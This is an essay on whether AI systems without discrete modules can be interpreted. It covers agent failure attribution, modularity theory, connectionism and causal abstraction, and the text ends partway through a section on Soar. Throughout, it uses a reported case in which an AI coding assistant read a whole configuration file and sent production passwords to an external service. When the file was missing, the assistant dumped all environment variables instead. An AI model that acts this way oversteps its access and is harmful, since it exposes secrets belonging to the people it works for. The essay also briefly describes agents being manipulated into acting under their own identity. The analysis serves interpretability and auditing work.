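# Can an AI system without discrete modules be interpreted?

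## What a module is, and what it means to find where a decision was made

Interpretability research tries to explain why an AI system acted as it did, in terms that a person can test. People explain most machines by their parts. A mechanic who wants to know why a car stalled looks for the part that failed, and a programmer looks for the faulty function. This works because designers build cars and programs out of modules, which are parts that do one job each and affect the rest only through a narrow interface. Engineers don't design large language models, the neural networks behind current chatbots and AI agents, this way. They choose a general layout, and a training process sets billions of numbers inside it, but nobody assigns a job to any one of those numbers. Some researchers go further and think that any system with general intelligence, neural network or not, would lack clean modules.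 This raises the questions of whether people can still understand such systems and where in them an investigator should look for a decision.

The second question comes up in ordinary office work. TechRadar's *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* describes an engineer who asked an AI coding assistant to examine some proposed software changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to an access token in a configuration file, which also held production passwords and credentials for two other company systems. The assistant read the entire file in 10 sessions over three weeks, and each time the contents went to an external AI service. (The account comes from NordLayer, which observed the sessions through its own monitoring product and sells that product to detect this kind of problem.) An auditor might then ask where the assistant decided to send the passwords.

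If an ordinary modular program had sent the file, the auditor could expect to trace the decision to the one component that handles uploads. Its log would record the call and the inputs, and its source code would contain the condition for sending the file. The auditor could give the component the same inputs, watch it send the file again, correct the condition and repeat the test. The auditor could largely ignore the rest of the program, because it could affect the upload only through those inputs.

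An AI agent leaves a log too, but the log mostly records what happened and in what order. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five partner agencies issued guidance on agents that lists "accountability gaps" among the risks (CISA, 2026). TechInformed describes a scenario from the guidance in which an outsider with few privileges manipulates a trusted agent into acting for him. The action runs under the agent's own identity, so the log may look normal.

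### Spread over steps, spread over layers

An agent of this kind is a language model inside a software loop. The model writes a command, the software executes it and adds the result to the text, and the model writes the next command. A decision can therefore spread over many steps. Research on *failure attribution* tries to find the step that caused a run to fail. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes these runs as dozens or even hundreds of steps long.

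Definitions of that step differ. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) looks for the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. *FALAT* (2026) looks for an error whose correction would recover the outcome. *DeFA* (2026) gives an example in which one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12. A second agent uses the table to compare two rankings at step 16, and this comparison leads to a wrong count at step 19. For each step that could plausibly be at fault, a language model acting as judge assesses whether a correct alternative was feasible at that point and whether substituting it would have turned failure into success. It selects step 16, which matches the benchmark's own annotation.

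The same test gives more than one answer for the leaked passwords. The leak would not have happened if the project's instructions had pointed elsewhere, if somebody had moved the passwords to another file, or if the assistant had extracted one line instead of reading everything. Only the last is a change to what the assistant did. An auditor who wants one location has to say beforehand which kinds of change count, and that choice depends on what the audit is for.

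The search is difficult even when people agree on what to look for. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), language models read the failure logs of systems made of several agents. They named the responsible agent most accurately when shown the whole log at once, at 51 to 55 per cent depending on the condition, but this made the exact step harder to find in a long history. On the harder, hand-crafted logs of the same benchmark, *Who Broke the System?* (2026) reports many predictions that were more than 30 steps from the true step. That analysis used a model with about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and stronger models may well come closer.

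Suppose the auditor does settle on one step, the moment when the assistant wrote the command to read the whole file. The question then moves inside the network. Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer receives text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. In each layer, *attention heads* bring information from earlier tokens into the vector of the current one, and a feed-forward network then processes each vector separately. Neither of them replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

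x′ = x + a(x), and then x″ = x′ + m(x′)

In this formula, x is the vector entering the layer, a(x) is the combined output of the attention heads (which also depends on the earlier tokens), and m(x′) is the output of the feed-forward network. The formula leaves out some rescaling. Researchers call the running sum the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores are converted into probabilities. The software then uses the probabilities to pick one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The *weights* are the numbers that training fixes, and the *activations* are the numbers that the network computes for a particular input.

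Because the stream is a sum, the score of any next token splits, rescaling aside, into one contribution from each component. The auditor can't tell from these contributions alone what caused the decision, because every component after the first computed its contribution from a stream that already contained the earlier ones. A head in layer 40 may supply most of the score for a file name, but only because something in layer 12 changed what the head received. Moreover, a command consists of many tokens, and each takes its own pass through all the layers.

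### Strict modules and loose ones

A transformer has parts, such as heads and layers. Whether they are modules depends on the definition of "module", and there are at least two serious definitions.

The stricter definition of a module comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's 1983 book, *The Modularity of Mind*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), Fodor listed nine features, including speed, automatic operation, a restricted subject matter and a characteristic way of breaking down. A system counts as modular if it has most of them to an appreciable degree. One feature, *informational encapsulation*, is more or less essential. It means that the system can process an input using only that input and its own private store of information. The usual example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. The lines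 still look unequal to a viewer who has just measured them, because the visual system cannot use the measurement.

Fodor applied this idea to perception and language. He held that the central systems, which determine what a person believes and what to do next, are not modular. If he was right, an auditor examining a mind would find modules for seeing and parsing sentences, but none for deciding to send a file. Later theorists such as Dan Sperber and Peter Carruthers think the whole mind is modular, but they use a weaker notion of a module.

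Engineers define modules less strictly than Fodor does. Bryson's *Cross-Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture* defines modularity as the decomposition of an agent's intelligence into smaller, relatively autonomous units, and explicitly does not require these units to be sealed off from one another, as Fodor's are. She thinks the most useful modules are organized by ability, so that one module holds the perception and action routines for a skill, along with whatever the skill needs to remember. This makes each component simpler to build. Her later chapter, *Modular Representations of Cognitive Phenomena in AI, Psychology and Neuroscience*, adds that modules that are both simple and autonomous tend to interfere with one another, so most modular systems include some way of arbitrating between them. Where one component does the arbitrating, an auditor can identify it as the place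 where a decision was made, even though the modules are not sealed off from one another.

The same chapter uses Fodor's distinction between *vertical* modules, which are particular skills such as mathematics, and *horizontal* modules, which are faculties such as memory or judgement that serve every skill. Anyone designing a *cognitive architecture* has to decide how to combine the two. A cognitive architecture is a fixed design for a whole mind that specifies its memories, its processes and how they interact. Thorisson and Helgason (2012) describe cognitive architectures in practice as relatively large software systems with many different parts that work together on problems in more than one domain.

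### Tight integration and functions that fit in no box

Kristinn Thórisson, a computer scientist at Reykjavik University, made an influential argument against expecting clean modules in a general intelligence. In *Integrated A.I. systems* (2007), he argued that the broad abilities of humans and animals come from a large set of different, tightly integrated mechanisms, and that artificial systems with similarly broad abilities will have to reproduce some of that set, quite possibly a large portion.

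Here, two parts are tightly coupled when any change in one produces a proportional change in the other, and loosely coupled when the effect is delayed, small, coarse or noisy. If the coupling is permanently one to one, Thórisson treats the pair as a single component. Couplings also differ in how rich they are, from a yes-or-no signal to a large body of shared information. When they are both tight and rich, nobody can work out the state of one part without knowing something about the others. For the purposes of interpretation, a system is tightly integrated when this is true throughout it. Many processes continually affect one another, so studying one alone gives a distorted picture of it. Thórisson concluded that a model of one small component of a mind, built in isolation, would be incorrect, not just incomplete.

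That conclusion seems to go further than the premises allow. Thórisson describes the couplings in a human mind as a mixture of loose and tight, simple and rich, and where a coupling is loose, studying the parts in isolation should do little damage. We would need to measure how much of a given system is tightly coupled. A tightly integrated system can also be built from modules. Thórisson (2009), in *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I.*, describes two systems from his own research, one that let a Honda robot play board games with children and one that acted as a radio host and learned to avoid interrupting people. Both consisted of small, separate modules, and removing any one module broke the system.

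Another difficulty is that some functions could not fit inside any module. In *Holistic Intelligence* (2009), Thórisson and Nivel called these functions *transversal*, meaning that they affect the design and organisation of the whole system. Their examples are attention, learning and a grasp of time. A household robot must wash the dishes, cook and play with the cat, but it must also drop whatever it is doing when the cat jumps into the washing machine. To manage this, it has to direct limited computing power to what matters, which affects all its activities. It also has to learn from patterns of interaction between components anywhere in the architecture. Time also affects the whole system. A deadline, such as reaching the bank before it closes, has meaning only in relation to a goal, here getting money for the babysitter, and it can alter almost any action on the way.

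Even if attention were a single module that the others report to, each of the others would need a way to be slowed, interrupted or given a new priority, so a good part of attention would sit inside them. (Attention heads in a transformer are different. They move information between tokens and do not divide effort among tasks.) Thórisson and Nivel argue from what a general intelligence would need, and report no experiment. Their argument makes it likely that some functions will have no single location. It does not show that particular decisions have none, because one identifiable event may still determine the outcome of a process that runs through the whole system on a given occasion.

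### Three things that "no modules" can mean

Much disagreement about whether people can interpret such systems comes from running together three claims of very different strength.

In the weakest sense, a system without discrete modules has *no functional boxes*. It has no component called "planning" or "language", but it does consist of small pieces that a person can read. Thórisson and his colleagues moved towards very small building blocks with simple rules of operation, and their architecture AERA is a system of this kind. An inspector can follow which piece triggered which. This is laborious because there are so many pieces, and the inspector also has to explain what thousands of them do together.

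A stronger claim is that a system has *no specialised units*, although its activations still contain separable subspaces. For example, a network with just two units could record "this file holds passwords" by adding (1, 1) to their outputs, and "the user asked for this file" by adding (1, −1). If both are true, the outputs are (2, 0). If only the first is true, they are (1, 1). Each unit responds to both facts, so neither unit's output alone reliably shows whether either fact is true. But the sum of the two outputs is 2 when the file holds passwords and 0 when it does not, whether or not the user asked for it. The first output minus the second is 2 when the user asked for the file and 0 when they did not, whatever the file holds. The two facts are perfectly separable, along directions that do not line up with the units. Researchers call this a *distributed representation*. Large networks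 can also represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called *superposition*, and the readings then interfere with one another.

The strongest claim is that a system has no separable computations, in units, directions or anything else. Some advocates of dynamical systems theory come close to saying this about minds. Bryson writes that advocates of the theory's most extreme form resist treating anything in the universe, including intelligence, as segmented, and take process to be continuous. She grants that behaviour must rest on highly distributed activity at some level, because nervous systems work that way. However, the theory's successes were with rhythmic movements such as swimming and walking. At the time of her review, it had not dealt with mixed sequences such as building a nest or starting a car. An agent's work on a software project looks much more like those mixed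 sequences.

Evidence that a network lacks one kind of module is often taken as evidence that it lacks another. If no single unit in a network represents passwords, that is evidence against specialised units but not against separable subspaces. An auditor would have nothing smaller than the whole system to find only if the network had no separable computations.

### Taking a part out

The oldest way to test such claims is *ablation*, in which a researcher removes part of the system, or sets that part's output to zero, and observes what fails. The practice comes from the study of brain injury. Some patients, for example, lose the ability to recognise faces but keep the rest of their vision.

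If damage to a part harms function A and spares function B, the part may serve A, or A may just be more demanding and suffer first from any damage. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a *double dissociation*, in which damage to one part harms A and spares B, while damage to another does the reverse. A difference in how demanding the functions are cannot easily explain both results. Even so, a double dissociation does not establish that either part does only one job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a system "strongly localized" only if its circuitry is both confined to a limited area and dedicated to that system alone, and the second condition often fails. Bryson notes, for example, that the primary visual cortex plays a part in learning Braille, which people read by touch.

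Researchers have recently applied the method to language models. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) scores damaged models on a test battery for aphasia, the loss of language through brain injury. Damage to the feed-forward networks led to vague content, formulaic strings and drift away from the prompt, while damage to attention produced different symptoms. These differences hint at a double dissociation, but showing one would also require each kind of damage to leave the other function intact. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports that targeted lesions isolated circuits for distinct language functions, such as grammatical fluency, but that the resulting patterns of impairment were highly entangled.

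Ablation is less informative when a system is tightly integrated. In Thórisson's two robot systems, removing any module broke the whole system, so an inspector who relied on ablation would have learned that each module was necessary but very little about what it did.

### What an inspector may want

"Understanding" a system covers at least four aims, and success at one does not bring the others with it.

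An inspector may want to *read the contents* of the network, such as whether it registered that the file held passwords, or she may want to *locate the cause* of the act. These are different tasks because a network can carry information that plays no part in what it does next, and because the step that caused a failure need not look unusual from inside. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, found that a language model's internal activations only weakly distinguished the root-cause steps of failed agent runs from the other steps. They had to train a further encoder to transform the activations so that they were better suited to this task.

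*Predicting behaviour* may not require looking inside the system. After five sessions in which the coding assistant had read the whole configuration file, anyone with the log could have guessed what it would do in the sixth. That guess would not help predict what the assistant would do in different circumstances.

The remaining aim is to *change the system safely*, so that the fault goes away and nothing worse replaces it. Locating a cause is not enough for that. In the password case, the configuration file was an obvious candidate for the cause. The assistant came upon a fresh copy of the project without that file, which happened to test whether removing it would fix the fault. According to TechRadar, the assistant instead retrieved all the environment variables on the computer, exposing additional passwords.

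## Arguments from philosophy and theory: does explanation need separable parts?

A system is easiest to repair when someone can change one part without changing the rest. Many theorists have held that understanding a complex system depends on the same condition, so that a system without separable parts will be hard to explain as well as to repair.

### Strong links inside, weak links between

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, gave this idea its classic form in *The architecture of complexity* (1962). His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles.

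Suppose the building has two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. Each cubicle shares a partition with its neighbour in the same room and a wall with one cubicle in the other room. The matrix below gives illustrative rates of heat flow between each pair of cubicles, per hour and per degree of temperature difference.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| A2 | 1 | – | 0 | 0.01 |
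| B1 | 0.01 | 0 | – | 1 |
| B2 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

The large numbers fall into two blocks, one for each room, and everything outside the blocks is small or zero. Simon called a system with such a matrix *nearly decomposable*. If Tᵢ is the temperature of cubicle i and rᵢⱼ is the entry for cubicles i and j, each temperature changes according to

dTᵢ/dt = Σⱼ rᵢⱼ (Tⱼ − Tᵢ)

The cubicles might start at 30 and 20 degrees in room A, and at 16 and 10 degrees in room B. The equations imply that the difference within a room shrinks at a rate of about 2 per hour, while the difference between the room averages shrinks at 0.02 per hour, a hundred times more slowly. After three hours, the cubicles in room A are within 0.03 degrees of each other. The room averages, which began 12 degrees apart, are still 11.3 degrees apart, and that gap takes a week to fall to about 0.4 degrees.

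Simon proposed that in such systems each block behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. An investigator can therefore study a room by itself for a few hours, then ignore the cubicles and follow the whole building with one thermometer per room. If the walls between rooms conducted heat as well as the partitions between cubicles do (a coefficient of 1 instead of 0.01), the room averages would converge about as fast as the cubicle temperatures, and neither simplification would work.

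Nearly decomposable systems are a tiny minority of the systems that are mathematically possible. Simon still thought they were common in nature, because complex things evolve much faster when they can be assembled from stable intermediate forms. He also saw that the evidence might be biased. We may largely fail to observe or understand complex systems without this structure, because working out their behaviour would take more memory and calculation than people can manage. He declined to say how much of the world is hierarchical and how much only looks that way to us.

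His evolutionary argument does not obviously carry over to neural networks. Training adjusts all the weights together rather than assembling a network from parts that were already stable on their own, so whether a trained network is nearly decomposable is an empirical question.

Simon himself made an exception for economies. Most prices depend mainly on the prices and quantities of a few other commodities, but consumption is strongly linked to most other parts of the economy. The functions that Thórisson and Nivel called transversal, such as attention, would be linked to the rest of a mind in a similar way, as the residual stream is to all the components of a transformer. The philosopher Paul Cilliers raised a broader doubt in his introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper. He found it a little optimistic to assume that links cutting across the hierarchy matter less, because these links are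 nonlinear and their effects are hard to predict in general. For instance, a smoke detector rarely sends a signal to other rooms, but a single alarm can make everyone leave the building.

### Splitting a system up and assigning the jobs

To fill in such a matrix, one must first decide what the parts are. In *Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson used cases from cell biology, neuroscience and genetics to examine two rules of thumb that scientists follow when making this decision. *Decomposition* separates a system into component functions and component structures. *Localisation* assigns responsibility for a function to a particular structure. An auditor who concludes that "the upload component sent the file" has relied on both. Bechtel and Richardson treat the rules as useful but fallible.

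The rules work least well in what Bechtel and Richardson call integrated systems, where the organisation of the whole helps determine what each component does. In yeast fermentation, for example, the cell uses a molecule called ATP in the early steps of breaking down sugar and makes more ATP in later steps, so the early steps depend on the later ones for their supply. A chemist can still isolate each enzyme and identify the reaction it speeds up. But to predict how fast the living cell will ferment sugar, the chemist also has to know how the products of each reaction affect the other reactions.

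Localisation can therefore still work when near-decomposability fails. *Decomposing complexity*, a thesis on biochemical pathways, defends analysing a pathway's parts in isolation and then using them to explain the whole, and holds that near-decomposability is the wrong kind of modularity to apply in this field. Silberstein and Chemero go further in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*. They argue that systems neuroscience already contains explanations that violate both localisation and decomposition. If they are right, either the notion of mechanistic explanation has to be broadened or some good explanations are not mechanistic.

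### Fodor on the processes that decide

In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor drew a bleak conclusion from his view that central systems are not modular. He thought that they settle what to believe much as scientists settle on theories. Any fact may bear on any hypothesis, so a finding in botany could matter to astronomy if somebody saw the connection. Fodor called this property *isotropy*. How well the evidence supports a hypothesis also depends on the whole body of beliefs, for example on which hypothesis keeps those beliefs simplest overall. He called processes with this property *Quinean*, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine.

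A process with both properties has no private store of information, so an investigator cannot isolate it and study it with a limited set of inputs. Fodor concluded that the more global a cognitive process is, the less anybody understands it, and he doubted that cognitive science would make much progress in explaining central thought.

Part of his evidence was the poor record of AI up to 1983. That evidence is much weaker now that language models can pick out relevant facts from long and varied texts and use them to write working software. This does not refute his claim about understanding, since engineers built these systems without first knowing how they would select those facts. But his conclusion seems stronger than his premises support. Even if any belief *could* bear on a decision, it does not follow that all of them *did* on a given occasion. An auditor asking about one leaked file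 needs to know only which beliefs affected that decision.

### The steam governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder questioned whether explanations of intelligent behaviour need internal parts that stand for things. His example in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995) is the governor of a steam engine, which keeps the engine's speed steady as the load and steam pressure vary. An engineer could build a governor that repeatedly measures the speed, compares it with the target, calculates a correction and adjusts the steam valve. This device would have parts that represent the speed and the error, and an inspector could point to the step that determined that the valve should close.

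James Watt's governor has no such steps. The engine turns a vertical spindle that carries two hinged arms with a heavy ball on each. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise. A linkage from the arms then closes the valve a little, which slows the engine. The angle of the arms, θ, obeys

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r (dθ/dt)

Here ω is the engine speed, n is the gearing between engine and spindle, l is the arm length, g is the acceleration due to gravity and r is a constant for friction at the hinges. The first term represents the outward push on the arms, the second represents the downward pull of gravity and the third represents the friction that damps their motion. Another equation gives the change in ω, which depends on the valve and therefore on θ.

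At a steady speed the arms stay at a constant angle, and the equation reduces to cos θ = g/(l n²ω²). With arms 30 centimetres long, the angle is about 34 degrees from the vertical when the spindle turns once a second, and about 68 degrees when it turns one and a half times a second. Van Gelder resisted the conclusion that the angle represents the speed, because the two correspond this neatly only when the speed is steady. While the load is changing, the angle lags behind the speed, and each continuously affects the other. In his view the pair of equations explains what happens, and describing one part as sending a message to another adds nothing.

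The example shows that a controller can sometimes be explained without internal representations, but the explanation still refers to parts. The constants l and n describe arms and gears, and an engineer whose engine surges will check the hinges. She could also clamp the arms at 34 degrees and see that the valve stays still at any engine speed, which would show that speed affects the valve only through the arms. Dynamical models have succeeded in the past, but Bechtel notes in *Dynamics and Decomposition* that models which assign tasks to components have a comparable record, for instance in metabolism and genetics.

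Equations explain the governor well because it has so few variables. An investigator with access to a neural network's weights already has all its equations, but they contain billions of numbers, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading them. The investigator needs larger units to reason with. People use beliefs and desires as such units when they explain one another's actions.

### Sixteen statements in one small network

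Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that some neural networks contain nothing that could be a belief in the everyday sense. They said that people ordinarily think of beliefs as separate states, each with a content that can be put into a sentence, and each able to cause other beliefs and actions. They called this view *propositional modularity*.

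Their example is Inspector Clouseau, who infers that a butler is lying. The butler claims to have spent the evening at the village hotel and returned on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief would support his inference. People ordinarily assume that there is a fact about whether he used one belief, the other, or both.

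To show how this could fail, Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network to classify 16 statements as true or false, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have fleas" (false). Each statement is encoded as 16 ones and zeros, one for each input unit. The input units feed four hidden units, which feed a single output unit, where a value near 1 means "true" and a value near 0 means "false". The network has 68 connection weights and five biases, which are constants added to the units' inputs. After training, it also correctly classified two statements that were not in its training set, "Cats have legs" (true) and "Cats have scales" (false).

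All the network's knowledge is in those 73 numbers. Each answer depends on many of them, and each number helps store information about many statements. Ramsey and colleagues inferred that no distinct part of the network represents the proposition that dogs have fur. They argued that it therefore makes no sense to ask whether the stored representation of that proposition played a causal role in a particular output.

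They then trained a second network on the same 16 statements plus "Fish have eggs". In a conventional database, the new entry would be the only difference. The two networks differed in many ways, throughout, and none of the differences corresponded to the added statement. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, but the authors could find no common feature in their units and weights on which a psychologist could base a general law.

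Their conclusion was conditional. If human memory works like these networks, then beliefs as common sense conceives them do not exist. For the purpose of interpreting AI systems, the important claim is the narrower one about causes, which does not depend on whether beliefs exist. (Stich himself later came to suspect that the claim that beliefs don't exist has no determinate truth value.)

### Whether a spread-out state can be a cause

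The step from "no distinct part" to "no causal role" is open to question. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, points out that it works only if a representation must be a discrete structure to cause anything, and that Ramsey and colleagues give no argument for this. A cause that geneticists treat as a single thing may look like an arbitrary collection of molecules to a biochemist, but it is still a cause. Her example, the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, is a poor one because the disease comes from a change to a single letter of DNA, which is a very local cause. The general point is still sound, since a traffic jam delays drivers even though no particular car is the jam.

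Another reply is to look for the missing units in activations instead of weights. When the first network receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. These values define a point in a four-dimensional space, and each statement has its own point. The positions can reflect similarity. *Deep Systematicity and Connectionist Representation*, a commentary on the philosopher Andy Clark, describes a network that classifies animals, in which the representation of a cat lies closer to that of a dog than to that of an elephant. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, had already proposed that the numbers in such networks correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use. On this view, a recognisable concept is a pattern over many units, so an investigator who examines single units is looking at too small a scale.

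Ramsey and colleagues answered that such patterns do not last long enough to be beliefs. A person can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it, whereas the network shows a pattern only while processing the relevant statement, and at most one pattern at a time. Some critics suggested that a belief might be the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues accepted that dispositions last, but said they cannot be separated. The same weights underlie all of them, so nobody can say that one disposition was active in an inference while another was idle.

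This is a reasonable answer to the question of what a long-standing belief is. It is much weaker against an auditor, who wants to know what caused a system's behavior on one occasion. She would want to find a temporary record in the coding assistant's activations that a file holds passwords, even if that record disappears when the run ends. The limit of one pattern at a time also matters less in a transformer, which computes a separate vector for every token at every layer. A single vector can represent several facts along different directions.

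Clark proposed a way to pick out the beliefs that caused an action without finding a separate state for each. According to Stich's *Do True Believers Exist?*, Clark's test counts a belief as a cause if the person would not have acted without it. Suppose someone sees a car crash and calls the emergency services. Her belief that there had been a crash was a cause, because she would not have called without it. She would still have called if she hadn't believed that cats have fur, so that belief was not a cause.

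Stich objected that the test fails when a system has a backup. Suppose Clouseau relied on his belief about the train and didn't think about the hotel. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and drawn the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train played no part in his reasoning. Ablation can fail in the same way, since another component may take over when a researcher removes the one that normally does the job.

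In a more careful version of the test, an investigator could remove Clouseau's belief about the train, keep his belief about the hotel in its idle state, and see whether he still drew the conclusion. That would give the right answer, but only if she could change one belief without disturbing the other. The dispute therefore depends on whether anyone can separately manipulate contents that share the same units.

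A computer may scatter a sentence across many memory addresses, yet somebody who knows the addresses can erase that sentence and leave the others intact. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a network might have a hidden scheme of the same kind, and that its discovery would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought their critics had to show that one was likely. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, offered a concrete counterexample, which Egan describes as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation. One could reply that whatever is causally separate in such a model isn't truly distributed. That would protect the argument by definition, but the investigator would still have the separate representations she wanted.

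### A formal test for a variable with no unit of its own

*Causal abstraction* is a way to test whether a network follows a hidden scheme. Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied it to neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). An investigator proposes a simple algorithm that might describe what the network does. The investigator then changes an intermediate value in the algorithm, makes what should be the matching change inside the network, and checks whether the two outputs still agree.

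For an algorithm with one intermediate value of interest, the definition runs as follows. Let h(x) be the network's hidden activations for input x, and let g be the rest of the network, so that the output is g(h(x)). The algorithm computes an intermediate value z(x) and then an output b(z(x), x), where the second x covers everything else that it uses. An *alignment* is a reversible map φ that rewrites the activations as two parts, φ(h(x)) = (u(x), v(x)), together with a rule for reading z from u. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under φ if two conditions hold for all inputs x and x′:

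1. the rule applied to u(x) gives z(x);
2. g(φ⁻¹(u(x′), v(x))) = b(z(x′), x).

The second condition describes an *interchange intervention*. The investigator runs the network on x, replaces only the part that supposedly holds z with the corresponding part from a run on x′, and lets the network finish. The output must match what the algorithm would give for x if z were set to its value for x′.

The two-unit network from the previous section shows how the test finds a variable that no single unit holds. Let P be 1 if a file contains passwords and 0 otherwise, and let Q be 1 if the user asked for the file and 0 otherwise. The hidden units have outputs h₁ = P + Q and h₂ = P − Q. An added output unit computes a caution score, ½h₁ + 1½h₂, which equals 2P − Q. The system withholds the file when the score reaches 2, which happens only if the file contains passwords and the user did not ask for it.

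The proposed algorithm computes P and Q, then 2P − Q. The alignment uses the sum u = h₁ + h₂, which equals 2P, and the difference v = h₁ − h₂, which equals 2Q. Suppose x is a harmless file that the user asked for, with hidden outputs (1, −1) and a score of −1, and x′ is a password file that nobody asked for, with hidden outputs (1, 1). Transplanting u from x′ into x gives u = 2 and v = 2, so the hidden outputs become (2, 0) and the score becomes 1. The algorithm also gives 2 − 1 = 1 when P is changed to 1 and Q stays at 1. The match holds for every pair of inputs because the score always equals u − ½v.

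Transplanting a single unit cannot change P alone. The first unit's output is 1 in both runs, so transplanting it changes nothing, although the two files differ on both facts. Transplanting the second unit gives (1, 1), which changes both facts. An investigator restricted to single units would conclude that the network does not represent P separately, but with the right direction she can change P without changing Q. Ramsey and colleagues had conceded that a network might contain a hidden separable scheme of this kind, but they saw no serious reason to expect one.

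### When too many explanations pass

The definition places no limit on the map φ, which is a serious weakness. Suppose someone proposes a different algorithm for the same network. This algorithm first computes X, which is 1 if P and Q differ and 0 if they are the same. It then recovers P from X and Q, and computes the score.

No linear function of the hidden outputs gives X, but a lookup table can. The table maps (0, 0) to X = 0, Q = 0 and (1, 1) to X = 1, Q = 0. For the two cases where the user asked for the file, it maps (1, −1) to X = 1, Q = 1 and (2, 0) to X = 0, Q = 1. The table is reversible, and every combination of X and Q has its own hidden state, so transplanting X always produces a state with the score that the new algorithm predicts. The new algorithm passes perfectly, even though the investigator's table computed X.

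Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the alignments may be arbitrarily complicated non-linear maps. They also fitted flexible maps to language models with random weights and obtained perfect agreement with an algorithm for a task the models could not do. Perfect agreement can therefore come from the flexibility of the map rather than from anything the network learned.

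Restricting the map to linear functions rules out X but still leaves more than one explanation. One algorithm computes the count P + Q and the difference P − Q as its intermediate values, then combines them as ½(P + Q) + 1½(P − Q). Each value corresponds to one hidden unit, which is the simplest possible map, and every transplant gives the predicted score. The algorithm that computes P and Q also passes, so the same two units support two accounts of the network's intermediate computations.

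Throughout their experiments in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues found what statisticians call *non-identifiability*, meaning that the evidence does not determine a unique answer. They used Boolean functions (functions of true-or-false inputs) and networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also match one network, and one algorithm could match it in more than one place.

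Further assumptions can rule out some of the competing accounts. One is that a transplant should produce only states that the network reaches in ordinary use. Suppose the count is taken from a run on a password file that nobody asked for and transplanted into a run where both facts are false. The hidden outputs are then (1, 0), which no combination of P and Q produces. The account in terms of the count and the difference therefore relies partly on how the network behaves in states that it never reaches in ordinary use.

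| Intermediate values | Passes the transplant test | Map is linear | Transplants stay within normal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | yes | yes | yes |
| X and Q | yes | no | yes |
| P + Q and P − Q | yes | yes | no |

In this example, the assumptions of linearity and normal states together leave only P and Q, apart from trivial relabellings such as "holds no passwords". Neither assumption would be enough alone.

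Large networks need more safeguards. An investigator can fit the map on some inputs and test it on others to detect a lookup table that has only memorised its cases, but this test won't detect a map flexible enough to learn the task itself. To check for that, she can run the same search on an untrained network of the same design. If the search does equally well there, her result is not evidence about what the network learned in training. She can also fix the algorithm and the layer in advance, so that she doesn't try many combinations and report the one that happened to fit.

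This argument depends mainly on the assumption that networks store information linearly, and the definition of causal abstraction gives no support for that assumption. If a network stores a fact along a curved path, a linear search may miss it, while a search flexible enough to find it may also find facts that the network never used. Whether trained networks keep different facts in separate linear subspaces is an empirical question.

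How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the auditor needs. If she only needs to lower the caution score, any alignment that passes the test will give her a change to the activations that lowers it. If she needs to know whether the system registered that the file held passwords before it acted, she has to decide between P and X, and passing the test can't settle that unless she has an independent reason to trust the map.

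## Cognitive architectures built from named modules

The designers of most cognitive architectures decide in advance which component holds goals, which holds facts and which chooses the next action, so an auditor knows where to look for each. In a neural network, she has to work out for herself what the activations mean, and more than one interpretation may pass her tests. Langley, Laird and Rogers (2009), in *Cognitive architectures*, compare an architecture to a building, whose rooms are permanent but whose furniture can be moved or replaced. The furniture corresponds to an agent's beliefs and skills. If the agent learns, even its designers may not know which beliefs and skills its components contain.

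### One decision in Soar

Soar, in development since the early 1980s, is one of the two oldest and most widely used cognitive architectures. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes how it chooses what to do. Soar chooses among *operators*, which are actions such as moving a block, retrieving a memory or opening a file. Its *working memory* holds the current situation and goals. Its knowledge about operators consists of if-then rules that respond to the contents of working memory.

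Suppose a Soar agent faces a simplified version of the coding assistant's task, and can either read the whole configuration file or extract the one line with the access token. A single *decision cycle* has five phases:

1. *Input.* Soar adds new perceptions and retrieved memories to working memory, including the fact that the file holds passwords.
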